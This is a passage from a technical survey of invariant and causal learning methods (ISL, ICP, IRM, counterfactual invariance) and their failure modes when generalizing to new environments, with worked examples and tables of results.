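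Ge, Arık and colleagues (2022), in *Invariant Structure Learning for Better Generalization and Causal Explainability*, start with named variables and learn a graph as well as a predictor. Their method, Invariant Structure Learning (ISL), fits a neural network in each environment that reconstructs every variable from the others. The networks share the layer that selects inputs for predicting the label, so they have to agree on the label's causes. A penalty pushes each graph to contain no cycles. If W is the matrix of arrow strengths between n variables, the penalty depends on

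h(W) = Tr(exp(W∘W)) − n,

where W∘W contains the squared strengths and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. This is zero exactly when the graph has no cycles. With two variables that each cause the other with strength 1, it is about 1.09, and it falls to zero if either arrow disappears. ISL then keeps only the arrows that appear in every environment, and retrains the final part of the predictor on the causes it has selected.

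If the data are not divided into environments, ISL creates some by clustering similar examples. This is risky because the clusters may depend on effects of the label. Peters and colleagues show that splitting a single dataset preserves ICP's guarantee if the split uses a variable that is not an effect of the label, such as one that precedes it in time. Splitting by an effect can break the invariance. For instance, patients with severe symptoms but little exposure probably became ill from something else, so the relation between exposure and disease is different among patients with severe symptoms.

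ICP can also help choose what information an agent should use in *reinforcement learning*, where the agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, give the example of a dishwashing robot, which should ignore the wallpaper. The method has to find indirect causes of the reward as well as its causal parents. In CartPole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart, the cart's position and the pole's angle determine the current reward, but the agent also needs their velocities to predict later rewards.

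### What each approach can answer

In a taxonomy that Schölkopf and colleagues adapt from earlier work, a purely statistical model can predict only while conditions stay the same. A causal graph, together with the distribution of each variable given its parents, can also predict the results of interventions. Counterfactual questions require structural equations with explicit noise terms, because the answers depend on one individual's circumstances.

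Suppose, for example, that 50% of patients recover with a drug and 50% recover without it. Let T be 1 for patients who take the drug and 0 for the others, let Y be 1 for those who recover, and let the noise U be a fair coin toss that differs between patients. In one model, Y = U, so the drug does nothing. In another, Y = 1 exactly when T and U differ, so the drug cures half of the patients and prevents the other half from recovering. Both models have the same graph if we allow the first an arrow with no effect, and both predict the same recovery rates, so even a perfect randomized trial could not distinguish them. But the first model implies that a patient who took the drug and recovered would also have recovered without it, while the second implies that the patient would not have.

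ICP has the same limit. Peters and colleagues note that answering counterfactual questions would require knowing how an individual's noise in one environment relates to that same individual's noise in another, and nobody observes both. The table's answers about interventions depend on each method's assumptions holding and its output being correct.

| Approach | Data needed | Main assumptions | Output | Questions about interventions | Counterfactual questions |
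|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature learning, such as IRM | Raw or measured inputs and labels from several environments | The training environments reveal which relations are unstable | A representation and a predictor | No, since the features may be effects of the label | No |
| ICP | Measured variables from several environments | No environment changes the label's equation; no hidden common causes of the label and its parents | A set of causal parents, possibly incomplete, with confidence intervals for their effects | Partly: the direct effects of the parents it finds | No |
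| Graph surgery | Measured variables from one or more environments, and a causal graph | The graph is correct and marks every mechanism that may change | A stable predictor | Yes, where the graph and data determine the effect | No |
| Causal representation learning | Raw data, usually with interventions, several environments or extra labels | Varies; for example, sparse changes or a restricted distribution of the hidden variables | Hidden variables, their graph and their mechanisms | Yes, for the variables it recovers | Only if it recovers the right equations and noise terms |
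| iCaRL (hybrid) | Raw inputs and labels from several environments | The hidden variables produce the observations in the same way everywhere; no unobserved confounders | Hidden variables, the label's direct causes and a predictor | Partly: effects of the direct causes on the label | No |
| ISL (hybrid) | Measured variables, from several environments or divided by clustering | The label's causal structure is the same in every environment | A causal graph and a predictor | Yes, if the graph is correct and there are no hidden common causes | Not from the graph alone |

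## The argument that the causal structure need not be worked out

Graph surgery needs a causal graph before it can start, and causal representation learning aims to recover one from raw data. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that someone who only wants good predictions can usually avoid both. They write that the entire causal graph is rarely of interest, and that the focus is more often on invariances that help a model generalize to new distributions. Their reasoning can be put into five steps:

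1. The aim is to predict a label well in new environments.
2. An invariant predictor is enough for that aim.
3. Comparing data from several environments can reveal an invariant predictor.
4. When the inputs are pixels or similar raw data, a causal graph of the inputs is either meaningless or out of reach.
5. Therefore, nobody needs to find the causal graph.

Steps 1 to 3 already imply the conclusion, and step 4 adds a reason for wanting to avoid the graph.

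Other works make parts of the same argument. In a 2019 conference talk, *Learning Representations Using Causal Invariance*, Bottou considers several datasets that show the same concept with different biases. He proposes to find what they have in common by projecting the data into a representation that satisfies "a causal invariance criterion". In *Causal Learning for Socially Responsible AI*, Cheng, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2021) observe that causal graphs are often inaccessible, for instance when the inputs are pixels, and that IRM does not need to retrieve the direct causes of the label.

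None of these works treats causation as irrelevant. Arjovsky and colleagues describe IRM as a way to estimate "nonlinear, invariant, causal predictors", and they promote invariance as the main feature of causation. Bottou says the aim is to discover the mechanism behind the data instead of its superficial statistics. In the theory behind IRM, Arjovsky and colleagues state that a predictor is invariant across their full set of environments exactly when it uses only the label's causal parents and makes the best use of them. If so, training could find a causal predictor without anyone naming the causes. The argument is therefore that no one has to draw or recover an explicit causal graph.

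### A law without arrows

The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P, volume V, amount n and temperature T of a gas, where R is a constant. Arjovsky and colleagues give it, alongside Newton's law of gravitation, as their main example of an invariance without a clear causal graph.

Heating a gas from 300 to 600 kelvin in a sealed steel tank doubles its pressure. In a cylinder with a freely moving piston, the same heating doubles the volume and leaves the pressure unchanged. Anyone who measures the volume, temperature and amount of gas can calculate the pressure in both cases without a causal graph. This fits the claim that an invariant predictor is enough for prediction.

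But the relation between temperature and pressure alone differs between the two vessels. The law is invariant only because it includes the right variables, and Arjovsky and colleagues say that such laws appear once someone has described the phenomena with the correct variables. An engineer also can't use the law to work out what heating will do to the pressure without knowing which vessel holds the gas. The argument therefore depends on its first step, which limits the aim to prediction, since a hospital that wants to choose treatments needs more than an invariant predictor.

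The other half of the argument concerns images. Arjovsky and colleagues call it an "awkward assumption" that pixels have a meaningful causal graph. They consider it reasonable to assume that causation happens between the real-world concepts the camera captures, and that invariant correlations in images are a proxy for it. It is hard to dispute that a graph of a hundred thousand pixels would be useless, but some simpler causal knowledge may still be necessary.

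### The right invariance depends on the causal structure

The third step is that comparing environments can reveal an invariant predictor, but there are several kinds of invariance. As the example with exposure and fever showed, a feature can pass one test of invariance and fail another, depending on whether it causes the label or the label causes it. Wang and Veitch (2022) develop this into a general theory in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*.

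Wang and Veitch start from a system that screens photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the eye's blood vessels. Its performance differed across 11 clinics in Thailand. Possible reasons included the lighting in the room, worn cameras and inconsistent use of eye drops. They call such a factor Z spurious if it affects the photograph and is correlated with the label Y but does not cause Y. For instance, staff might leave the light on more often for patients with poor eyesight. In their model, a hidden common cause U connects Z and Y, and environments differ only in the distribution of U. They want a representation that would stay the same if someone changed only Z.

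Wang and Veitch prove that only three families of causal graph fit this description. Each implies a different condition on the desired representation.

| Causal structure | Example | What is the same in every environment |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal: the label causes the stable features | Retinopathy causes the damage visible in a photograph | The distribution of the features, given the label |
| Confounded outcome: the stable features cause the label, and U also affects the label directly | The text of a review affects whether readers call it helpful, but so does how upbeat they are | The distribution of the features |
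| Confounded descendant: the stable features cause the label, and U affects the label only through them | Medical tests reflect both causes and effects of a disease, and patient demographics influence the results | The distribution of the label, given the features |

IRM looks for a weaker version of the last of these conditions. In the anti-causal case, usually no predictor is optimal in every environment, because the share of each label can differ between environments. Wang and Veitch therefore propose reweighting the examples so that every environment has the same share of each label, and then applying IRM.

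Wang and Veitch tested both versions on a simplified Colored MNIST, in which each example has a label and two features, each equal to +1 or −1. The first feature stands for a digit's shape and matches the label 75% of the time in every environment. The second stands for colour and matches the label 80 to 95% of the time in the four training environments, but 10% in the test. In one experiment, the label causes both features, and the share of negative labels is 90%, 10%, 70% and 30% in the training environments and 50% in the test. In the other, shape causes the label and the label causes colour. The share of negative shapes takes those same values, so the share of negative labels is 70%, 30%, 60% and 40% in training and 50% in the test. The percentages below follow from the outputs they report for each model.

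| Data | Test accuracy of IRM | Test accuracy of reweighted IRM |
|---|---|---|
| The label causes the shape | 42.5% | 75% |
| The shape causes the label | 75% | 50% |

The best possible accuracy without colour is 75%. IRM fails in the first row because the probability of a label given the shape depends on how common each label is. When the shape is +1, the label is positive with probability 25% in the environment with the fewest positive labels and 96% in the one with the most. IRM treats this as instability and ends up using colour.

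In the second row, reweighting causes the failure by changing how often shape and label agree, to about 61% in two environments and 72% in the other two. This relation was stable in the original data but now looks unstable, and the model gives the same uninformative output for every input. This is a serious problem for the argument, since each method works perfectly on one dataset and fails on the other, and the datasets differ mainly in causal direction.

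A defender of the argument can reply that the problem disappears when the labels are equally common in every environment, which anyone with labelled data can check by counting. IRM solved the original version of this test, where half of the labels were positive in every environment and the data fit either causal direction. If the shares of the labels change only after training, the damage in an anti-causal problem is limited. Wang and Veitch show that the loss in each class stays the same and only the weight of each class changes. If a disease rises from 10% to 20% of patients, the average loss can at most double. This reply does not cover the confounded-outcome structure, where the best predictor can differ between environments even after training has removed every spurious factor.

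Another reply is to try all the invariance conditions and see which one leaves a useful predictor, but sometimes more than one does. In the three-variable example, where an exposure causes a disease that causes a symptom, class-conditional invariance keeps the symptom and IRM keeps the exposure. The training environments alone give no reason to prefer either. The choice depends on whether the way the disease produces the symptom could later change, which is a causal question.

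Some evidence from real data suggests that the match matters. Wang and Veitch cite a comparison by Combes and colleagues in which methods that align features within each class consistently outperformed methods that align them overall. Wang and Veitch attribute this to the anti-causal structure of the benchmarks. They offered this explanation after the results were known, so the comparison is weaker evidence than their simulations.

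### A graph with three parts

If the causal direction matters, how much of the graph does someone have to know? Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) give an answer for text in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. They start from "stress tests", in which a developer changes an irrelevant part of an input and checks whether the prediction changes. For example, replacing "Mexican" with "Indian" in a restaurant review should not affect the predicted sentiment.

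Let Z be the thing that should not matter, and let X(z) be the input that would have arisen if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor f is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′, with probability 1.

Counterfactual invariance concerns individual inputs, but nobody observes both X(z) and X(z′) for the same review. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive conditions that a counterfactually invariant predictor must satisfy in observed data.

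Veitch and colleagues show that it is unnecessary to list every hidden quality of a text, such as its topic, tone and style, and draw all the causal arrows between them, a task they call herculean. They instead divide the input into three parts: one that Z does not influence, one that does not influence the label, and one that Z influences and that also influences the label. (When the label causes the text, the division is similar.) Nobody has to identify these parts. One only needs to know whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text, and where the correlation between Z and the label comes from.

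- If the label causes the text, the predictions must be independent of Z among examples with the same label.
- If the text causes the label and a hidden common cause links Z to the label, the predictions must be independent of Z overall.
- If the text causes the label and the link comes from how the examples were selected, the predictions must again be independent of Z among examples with the same label. This result also requires the correlation to be purely spurious, so that once Z is known, the part of the text that Z does not influence is all that helps to predict the label.

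Film and product reviews show why the first two conditions differ. Suppose the task is to infer a film's star rating from a review, and the genre should not matter. The reviewer's opinion came first and shaped the text. If fans of romantic comedies give higher ratings than fans of horror, even a perfect predictor will predict higher ratings for romantic comedies on average. Genre should make no difference to the predictions among reviews with the same star rating, but it would be wrong to require the average prediction to be equal across genres.

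Suppose the task is to predict whether readers will find a product review helpful, and the prediction should not depend on the review's sentiment. Readers vote after reading the text. If book reviews are more positive than clothing reviews and also get more helpful votes, the type of product is a common cause of sentiment and votes. Comparing only reviews with the same vote would then be misleading. A poorly written review that still got a helpful vote is probably a book review, and so probably positive. Among reviews voted helpful, quality and sentiment are therefore correlated, even if they are independent overall.

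Veitch and colleagues turned the conditions into two training penalties. The marginal penalty measures how much the distribution of predictions differs between values of Z, and the conditional penalty measures the same difference within each label. In a test on Amazon clothing reviews, they altered the words "the" and "a" to carry information about a random Z that was correlated with the rating. Because the rating precedes the text, the conditional penalty is the right one. With this penalty, the share of predictions that changed when they switched Z fell to 1.4%. The marginal penalty reduced it to 2.8% at best, and strong enough versions of that penalty also reduced accuracy.

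Veitch and colleagues then used the sentiment of real reviews as Z and swapped positive adjectives for negative ones. The penalty that matched the causal direction made predictions less sensitive to the swap, for both an anti-causal task (recognizing clothing products) and a causal one (predicting helpfulness). On the anti-causal task, the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive than it was without a penalty. The matching penalty also gave the best accuracy when they changed the correlation between sentiment and label, though it somewhat reduced accuracy on data like the training set. They set the strength of the correlation and decided which task was causal, so the experiments do not test whether a developer could identify the direction in a less clear case.

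The method needs data from only one environment, but someone has to name and measure Z. Its testable conditions are necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance, so a model can meet them and still change its predictions when Z changes. Counterfactual invariance can also be too strict a goal. An enthusiastic reviewer might write a longer and more detailed review, which is more helpful. A counterfactually invariant predictor could not use the extra detail because sentiment influenced it, even if detail predicts helpfulness in every environment.

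*Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion and states it more strongly in its title. It proves that the correct independence condition depends on whether an attribute is independent of the label, causally related to it, linked to it by a common cause, or correlated with it through selection. This is a strong argument against using one penalty for every problem. But the list of relationships is short, and knowing which one applies is much less than having a model of the entire process.

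### Are image labels causes or effects?

Even this question about direction can be hard to answer. Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with a dialogue between two fictional students, Irma and Eric, who disagree about image classification. Irma reports Bernhard Schölkopf's view that recognizing MNIST digits is anti-causal, because the writer had a digit in mind before making the marks. Eric replies that most image classification is causal, because a human looks at the pixels and then writes down a label.

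One view concerns the digit that the writer intended, and the other concerns the label that an annotator recorded. These two variables nearly always agree, so it is easy to treat them as one. The causal direction in a particular dataset depends on how its labels arose. Irma gives the example of an X-ray labelled with the result of a tumour biopsy on the same patient. The label does not come from the image, so she expects that the problem could be anti-causal. If a radiologist had labelled the same X-ray by looking at it, Eric's account would apply.

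Knowing that people annotated the data doesn't establish the causal direction either. Veitch and colleagues used MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The annotators received the label first and wrote a sentence to match, so the label caused the text. The spurious cue is a negation such as "not", which is much more common in contradictions. As the theory predicts for an anti-causal task, the conditional penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy, while the marginal penalty did not improve on ordinary training.

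If Eric is right about most image datasets, annotators in every country would label a picture of a cow on a beach "cow". The full image is then already an invariant representation, and IRM's constraint does not require excluding the background. Irma accepts that ordinary training (ERM) has a good chance of success in such problems if there is enough data and the environments contain overlapping kinds of images. When data are scarce, ERM tends to learn simple patterns such as green ground, and she suggests that searching for invariance may still help. On this account, the relation between image and label is the same in every environment, and IRM corrects a failure to learn it from limited data.

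The causal direction is ambiguous even in Colored MNIST, the standard demonstration of IRM. Arjovsky and colleagues computed each label from the digit and then chose the colour from the label, so the shape is a cause of the label and the colour is an effect of it. Wang and Veitch call the task anti-causal in their conclusion, but they note in their appendix that the miniature version fits both directions if the labels are balanced. In that case the disagreement doesn't matter because both directions lead to the same predictor, but it would matter if one environment contained far more high digits than the other.

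### Which environments count

Whether a predictor is invariant depends on the range of environments. Arjovsky and colleagues define an environment as valid if the average label depends on its causal parents in the same way as before, the causal graph still has no cycles, and the variance of the label given its parents stays within a finite range. The equations for all other variables may otherwise change in any way.

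This definition uses the causal parents, so it is a demanding causal assumption. In the retina example, the disease affects the photograph, and nothing in the photograph causes the disease. If the equation that produces the photograph can change in any way, no feature of the photograph is safe to use, and the only invariant predictor gives every patient the average risk. Wang and Veitch allow only the distribution of the hidden common cause U to change, so damaged blood vessels look the same in all their environments and a model can use them.

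Both definitions are coherent, and which is better depends on the clinics. A camera too coarse to show small blood vessels would be a valid change under the first definition but not under the second. Data from the existing clinics can't show whether a future clinic will buy such a camera, but someone who knows how clinics take photographs can at least judge how likely that is.

Arjovsky and colleagues have a partial answer, because their linear guarantee does not need a causal graph and they can state what IRM requires in purely statistical terms. But a developer still needs a reason to believe that the relation between the invariant features and the label will hold in a hospital that has supplied no data. The natural reasons are causal, for example that the biology of a disease is the same everywhere while hospitals differ in how they prescribe aspirin.

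Cheng and colleagues also warn that IRM isn't guaranteed to remove every spurious correlation, because the result depends on the environments provided. The next section covers what happens when there are too few environments.

### Robust agents and implicit causal models

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, argue that a system that copes with enough changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model.

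The theorem is about an agent that makes one decision, such as predicting a label, and receives a utility. Its *regret* in an environment is the difference between the expected utility of the best possible policy there and that of its own policy. All variables have finitely many values. The result holds under these conditions:

- The decision does not affect the environment variables that determine the utility. Prediction tasks satisfy this, but controlling a robot does not.
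- The best policy depends on the distribution of the environment, so there is something to adapt to.
- The agent has a regret of at most δ under every mixture of *local interventions* on the environment's variables. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, for example by fixing its value or adding a constant to it.
- The agent knows which intervention has occurred. This makes its task easier, so an agent that copes without being told must have learned at least as much.

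Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all such environments, one can use the agent's policies alone to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of all variables that influence the utility. If δ is zero, the reconstruction is exact. For small δ, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and the graph may lack some weak arrows. "Almost all" excludes finely tuned coincidences, such as a variable that affects the variance of the utility but not its average. They also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

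A small example shows how decisions can reveal a causal model. Suppose an agent has to guess a binary variable Y without seeing any data, and gets one point if it is right. Y is normally 1 in 80% of cases. In the shifted environment, Y is left alone with probability q and otherwise forced to 0, so it is 1 with probability 0.8q. The best guess changes from 0 to 1 when 0.8q reaches 0.5, at q = 0.625. Someone who sees the agent change its guess at that point can calculate the original 80%.

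To learn how another variable X relates to Y, the observer also forces X to different values. This moves the point at which the agent changes its guess if X causes Y, but not if Y causes X. An agent that always guesses optimally therefore reveals the direction of causation, even if nobody asked it about causes. The proof by Richens and Everitt also finds the mixtures at which the best decision changes.

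In one way, the theorem supports the argument for ignoring the graph. It applies whatever the agent's training or architecture, so nobody has to draw a graph or build one into the system. If training produces a sufficiently robust agent, that agent has also learned the causal knowledge. Richens and Everitt describe the policy as "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that it can answer the same causal questions. The network need not contain anything that looks like a graph.

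An observer may be able to read a model of the world into any behaviour. *General agents contain world models* (2025) notes that classical theorems allow us to assign beliefs and goals even to a policy that acts at random, so being able to assign them does not show that the policy required them. The theorem of Richens and Everitt avoids this problem because it recovers the true causal model, and a random policy would not meet the regret bound.

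The theorem also undercuts the argument in another way. If a robust policy determines the causal model, then the training data and any built-in assumptions must together determine it too, or no algorithm could learn the policy from them. Richens and Everitt give the example of a label Y that causes a feature X. With enough data from one environment, a learner can find the joint distribution of X and Y, but that distribution is usually compatible with both causal directions. The learner then cannot adapt to every change in X and Y without further assumptions or data. Unlabelled data from the new environments can help, because if Y is the cause, a change in Y also changes the distribution of X. Richens and Everitt describe this as a causal discovery problem hidden inside the prediction problem. A developer who leaves out the graph still faces it.

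How much this matters for IRM is less clear, because the theorem requires robustness to interventions on every variable, including the label, while Arjovsky and colleagues exclude changes to how the average label depends on its parents. The theorem also concerns agents that do nearly as well as possible in each environment, whereas an invariant predictor is meant to protect against the worst case, even if it does less well in some environments. In the three-variable example, the rule based on the exposure has the lowest worst-case risk, but at s = 10 its squared error is 10, compared with 0.91 for the best rule in that environment, so its regret is about 9. The theorem therefore does not show that every useful invariant predictor contains a full causal model. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to a smaller set of changes still requires some causal knowledge, but their proof does not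 establish how much.

Later work has extended the result in two directions. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan adapted it to sequences of decisions that affect the environment. *General agents contain world models* considers agents that pursue many different goals in one fixed environment. These agents must also have learned a model of how their environment behaves, but handling changes to the environment requires strictly more knowledge than handling new goals.

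### How much causal knowledge is still needed

The argument is right that a complete causal graph is unnecessary. Five variables allow 29,281 causal graphs without cycles, but Wang and Veitch need to distinguish only three families of graphs to choose an invariance condition. None of their conditions requires identifying the hidden factors or how they affect one another.

But their experiments, and those of Veitch and colleagues, are good evidence that a developer needs some causal knowledge. To choose a method, the developer should know whether the label causes the features or the features cause the label, whether an unwanted correlation comes from a common cause or from selection, and which parts of the process may change. People who know how a dataset was made, as with the annotators of MNLI, can often answer these questions when an algorithm given only the finished dataset can't.

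Data augmentation can make it unnecessary to know the causal direction. Wang and Veitch prove that training a model to give the same representation to every altered version of an input yields the best counterfactually invariant predictor under all three causal structures. The alterations must cover every possible value of the spurious factors and must not affect the features that matter. Choosing such alterations still requires causal knowledge, because one must know which features matter. For example, it is safe to change the brightness of a retina photograph but not the number of broken blood vessels, and changing the colour of a bird may turn it into another species.

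Cheng and colleagues recommend that researchers state their causal assumptions and measure how a model performs when those assumptions fail. Following this advice is harder when a routine step introduces an assumption. Wang and Veitch report that people who use IRM tend to balance the labels across environments, often without documenting it. In their experiments, that step alone determined whether IRM found the stable feature.

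## When agreement across training environments is not enough

Suppose that a developer knows the causal direction, has picked the right invariance condition and has unlimited data from every training environment. The environments can still agree on an unstable feature. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, use a small example that we can again read as an exposure X1, a disease Y and a symptom X2:

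X1 ← noise with variance 0.5

Y ← X1 + noise with variance 0.5

X2 ← s·Y + noise with variance 1

At one hospital s is 0.5, and at the other it is 2. The best weight for predicting Y from X2 alone is s/(s² + 1), which is 0.4 at both hospitals, so the symptom passes IRM's test. Its average squared error over the two hospitals is 0.5, the same as that of the rule based on X1, so the cause and the symptom score equally under IRM. At a third hospital where s is −1, the best weight on the symptom would be −0.5.

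This agreement is a coincidence that depends on the two values of s. With several unstable features, no coincidence is necessary.

### More unstable features than environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, study a model in which the label y is 1 with probability η and −1 otherwise. The label determines the averages of two sets of features:

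z_c ~ N(y·μ_c, σ_c²·I)

z_e ~ N(y·μ_e, σ_e²·I)

x = f(z_c, z_e)

N(m, v·I) stands for independent Gaussian variables with means m and variance v. The features z_c are invariant because η, μ_c and σ_c² are the same in every environment, while the features z_e are unstable because μ_e and σ_e² depend on the environment. The model receives only x, a mixture of z_c and z_e from which some function can recover both. The number of unstable features is d_e, and the number of training environments is E, each with unlimited data.

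Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that if the mixture and the representation are linear, then, apart from special coincidences, the best solution to IRM is the invariant predictor exactly when the number of training environments, E, is greater than the dimension of the unstable features, d_e. Otherwise, some representation that uses unstable features satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower training loss than the invariant predictor.

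The following example of how this happens uses numbers that are not from their paper. It has two training environments, balanced labels, and two unstable features, a and b, each with variance 1. For a Gaussian feature with mean y·m and variance v, the best weight for predicting the log-odds of the label is 2m/v.

| | First training environment | Second training environment | New environment |
|---|---|---|---|
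| Mean of a when y = 1 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Mean of b when y = 1 | 1 | 3 | −3 |
| Best weight on a alone | 6 | 2 | −2 |
| Best weight on b alone | 2 | 6 | −6 |
| Best weight on a + b | 4 | 4 | −4 |

IRM rejects a and b individually but accepts their sum. Suppose we add one invariant feature with mean y and variance 1. Alone, it predicts the label with 84% accuracy in every environment. Combined with a + b, it reaches 99.9% in both training environments, so IRM selects the combination. In the new environment, the combination's accuracy falls to 1%. V-REx, which penalizes differences in loss between environments, would not reject the combination either, because the combination has the same loss in both training environments.

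More generally, a weighted sum p·z_e passes the test if p·μ_e = c·σ_e² in every training environment, for some constant c. This gives E linear equations in d_e + 1 unknowns (the weights p and the constant c), so a non-zero solution always exists when E ≤ d_e. Each additional environment removes one degree of freedom until only the invariant features are left.

This requirement is weaker than the one in the linear guarantee of Arjovsky and colleagues, and Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that fewer environments are not enough. They also point out that the older guarantee depends on the rank of the representation but does not show which rank the IRM objective would select. By this count, Colored MNIST meets the new requirement, with two training environments and one unstable feature, colour. Photographs probably come with too few environments, since Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data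 to have far more unstable features than invariant ones, and fewer environments than either.

### A rule that changes outside the training data

If the representation can be nonlinear, having enough training environments no longer guarantees that the predictor ignores unstable features. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores these features on almost all the training data but uses them elsewhere. They draw a ball around the average unstable features of each class in each training environment, large enough to contain nearly all of that class's examples. Inside the balls, the representation outputs only the stable features, z_c. Outside them, it also outputs the unstable features, z_e, and the final classifier uses both in the same way as ERM.

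For example, suppose there are 100 unstable features with variance 1 and two training environments. A typical example is about 10 units from the centre of its ball. If the balls have a radius of about 14, the theorem implies that at most about four in a million training examples fall outside them. On the rest, the predictor is identical to the invariant one. The IRMv1 penalty shrinks with the square of the fraction of examples outside the balls, so the difference barely affects it, and a finite dataset would probably contain no example that reveals the difference.

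If the centres for a new environment are at least 34 away from all the training centres, the predictor behaves like ERM on at least 97.9% of the new examples. The predictor's error rate there exceeds 95% if the new environment also reverses the relation between the unstable features and the label strongly enough, and if the training environments were similar enough for ERM's rule to work in each of them.

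This proves that such a predictor exists and that the objective hardly penalizes it, but not that training a neural network would find it. The construction also requires new examples to look different from the training data. In Colored MNIST, every environment contains both red and green digits, so there is no region outside the training data where the rule could change.

Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM offers no fundamental improvement over ERM in this nonlinear setting. They argue that ERM would also do well if the training environments covered the space of possible environments. Their conclusion is too strong for data like Colored MNIST, where the training and test inputs overlap but the test correlation is far outside the training range. ERM fails there, while IRM recovers most of the lost accuracy.

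### Two bits and an extra solution

Even on overlapping data, IRMv1 can fail because its penalty is weaker than the ideal IRM constraint. The ideal constraint requires the average label at every feature value to match across environments, while the penalty only measures whether multiplying all the predictions by one constant would reduce the loss.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows the difference between ideal IRM and the IRMv1 condition in a two-bit version of Colored MNIST. The label Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The first bit, X1, stands for shape and differs from Y with probability α in every environment. The second, X2, stands for colour and differs from Y with probability β, which varies between environments. With the original values, α = 0.25 and β = 0.1 and 0.2, ideal IRM and the IRMv1 condition both select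 the rule based on shape. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.2 and 0.25, the two select different rules.

To see why, let a rule predict a when both bits are 1, and b when X1 is 1 and X2 is −1. When both bits change sign, so does the prediction. For squared error, the IRMv1 penalty is zero if

a²(0.9 − 0.8β) + b²(0.1 + 0.8β) = a(0.9 − β) + b(β − 0.1).

Both sides of the equation are linear in β, so if it holds for two values of β, it holds for all of them, and adding more environments cannot eliminate any solution. Subtracting the equations for two environments leaves either a = b or a + b = 1.25. If a = b, the solutions are the rule based on shape, with a = b = 0.8, and the rule that always predicts zero. If a + b = 1.25, there are two more solutions, in which a and b are 0.96 and 0.29 in either order.

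| Rule | a | b | Loss at β = 0.2 | Loss at β = 0.25 | Loss at β = 0.9 (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Shape only (ideal IRM) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Extra solution (IRMv1 with very large λ) | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The losses are half the mean squared error. The extra solution has the lowest training loss of the rules with zero penalty, so IRMv1 selects it when λ is very large. It relies on colour even more than ERM does. At β = 0.2, it is slightly overconfident when shape and colour agree, predicting 0.96 where the average label is 0.95, and underconfident when they disagree, predicting 0.29 where the average is 0.38. The two errors cancel in the penalty because scaling up all the predictions would increase the first error and reduce the second.

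The harm here is limited. All the rules except the last follow the shape whenever the bits disagree, so they are right 90% of the time in every environment and differ only in confidence. By the same algebra, the extra solutions exist only if α is below about 0.146, so the original Colored MNIST, with α = 0.25, does not have them. IRMv1 can therefore fail in a new way when the invariant feature becomes more reliable, even though that should make the problem easier. Kamath and colleagues found a similar failure with the logistic loss at α = 0.05.

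They also trained neural networks on coloured digits with 100 random choices of settings. IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM on the original task. In the failure case the two were about equal, although the theory predicts that IRMv1 will do worse. The gap was clearer with a network that processed shape and colour separately, which is closer to the two-bit model.

Sampling error can also leave IRMv1 with no useful exact solution. Kamath and colleagues took three environments with α = 0.25 and shifted the values slightly, to 0.245, 0.255 and 0.251, to imitate this error. The only rule that then satisfied the IRMv1 condition exactly was the one that always predicts zero. The penalty weight λ therefore has to be large enough to suppress colour without suppressing everything else, and the right range depends on the amount of data.

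Even ideal IRM can choose badly if there are two invariant predictors. In another example by Kamath and colleagues, one predictor has a loss of 0.47 in every environment and the other has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ depends on the environment. If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM picks the second, even though its worst-case loss is higher if θ can be positive in other environments.

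Whether an invariance carries over to new environments depends on how the environments are related. Suppose they vary with some parameter, such as time. Kamath and colleagues prove that if the data distribution changes continuously with the parameter, even infinitely many training environments may not be enough, because the distribution can later start changing in a different way. If the change is *analytic*, meaning that its course over any short interval determines the rest, then almost any two environments are enough for ideal IRM when the inputs and labels take finitely many values. This assumption is hard to justify for hospitals, where a new device or policy can alter the data abruptly.

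### Two repairs

One repair targets unstable features that give no information about the label beyond what the invariant features provide. Suppose an animal's shape, s = ±1, fully determines its label, and the background, b = ±1, matches the shape in 90% of training examples. The score s + 0.5b has the right sign for every training example. It also passes IRM's test, because each value of the score corresponds to the same label in every environment. But if a cow with s = 1 appears against a new background with b = −3, the score is −0.5 and the model misclassifies it.

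*When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) cites a result by Ahuja and colleagues that invariance alone cannot remove the unstable feature when a hidden common cause links it to the invariant one. Adding a penalty can help, such as an *information bottleneck*, which favours the representation that carries the least information. In the example, s has an entropy of 1 bit and the score s + 0.5b has about 1.47 bits, so the penalty favours dropping the background. This works because the shape alone is enough to predict the label. In the Gaussian example, the sum a + b improves the predictions, so an information penalty gives no clear reason to drop it. The penalty also works only if the shapes in the new environment resemble those in training, since ignoring the background does not help the model recognise an unfamiliar animal.

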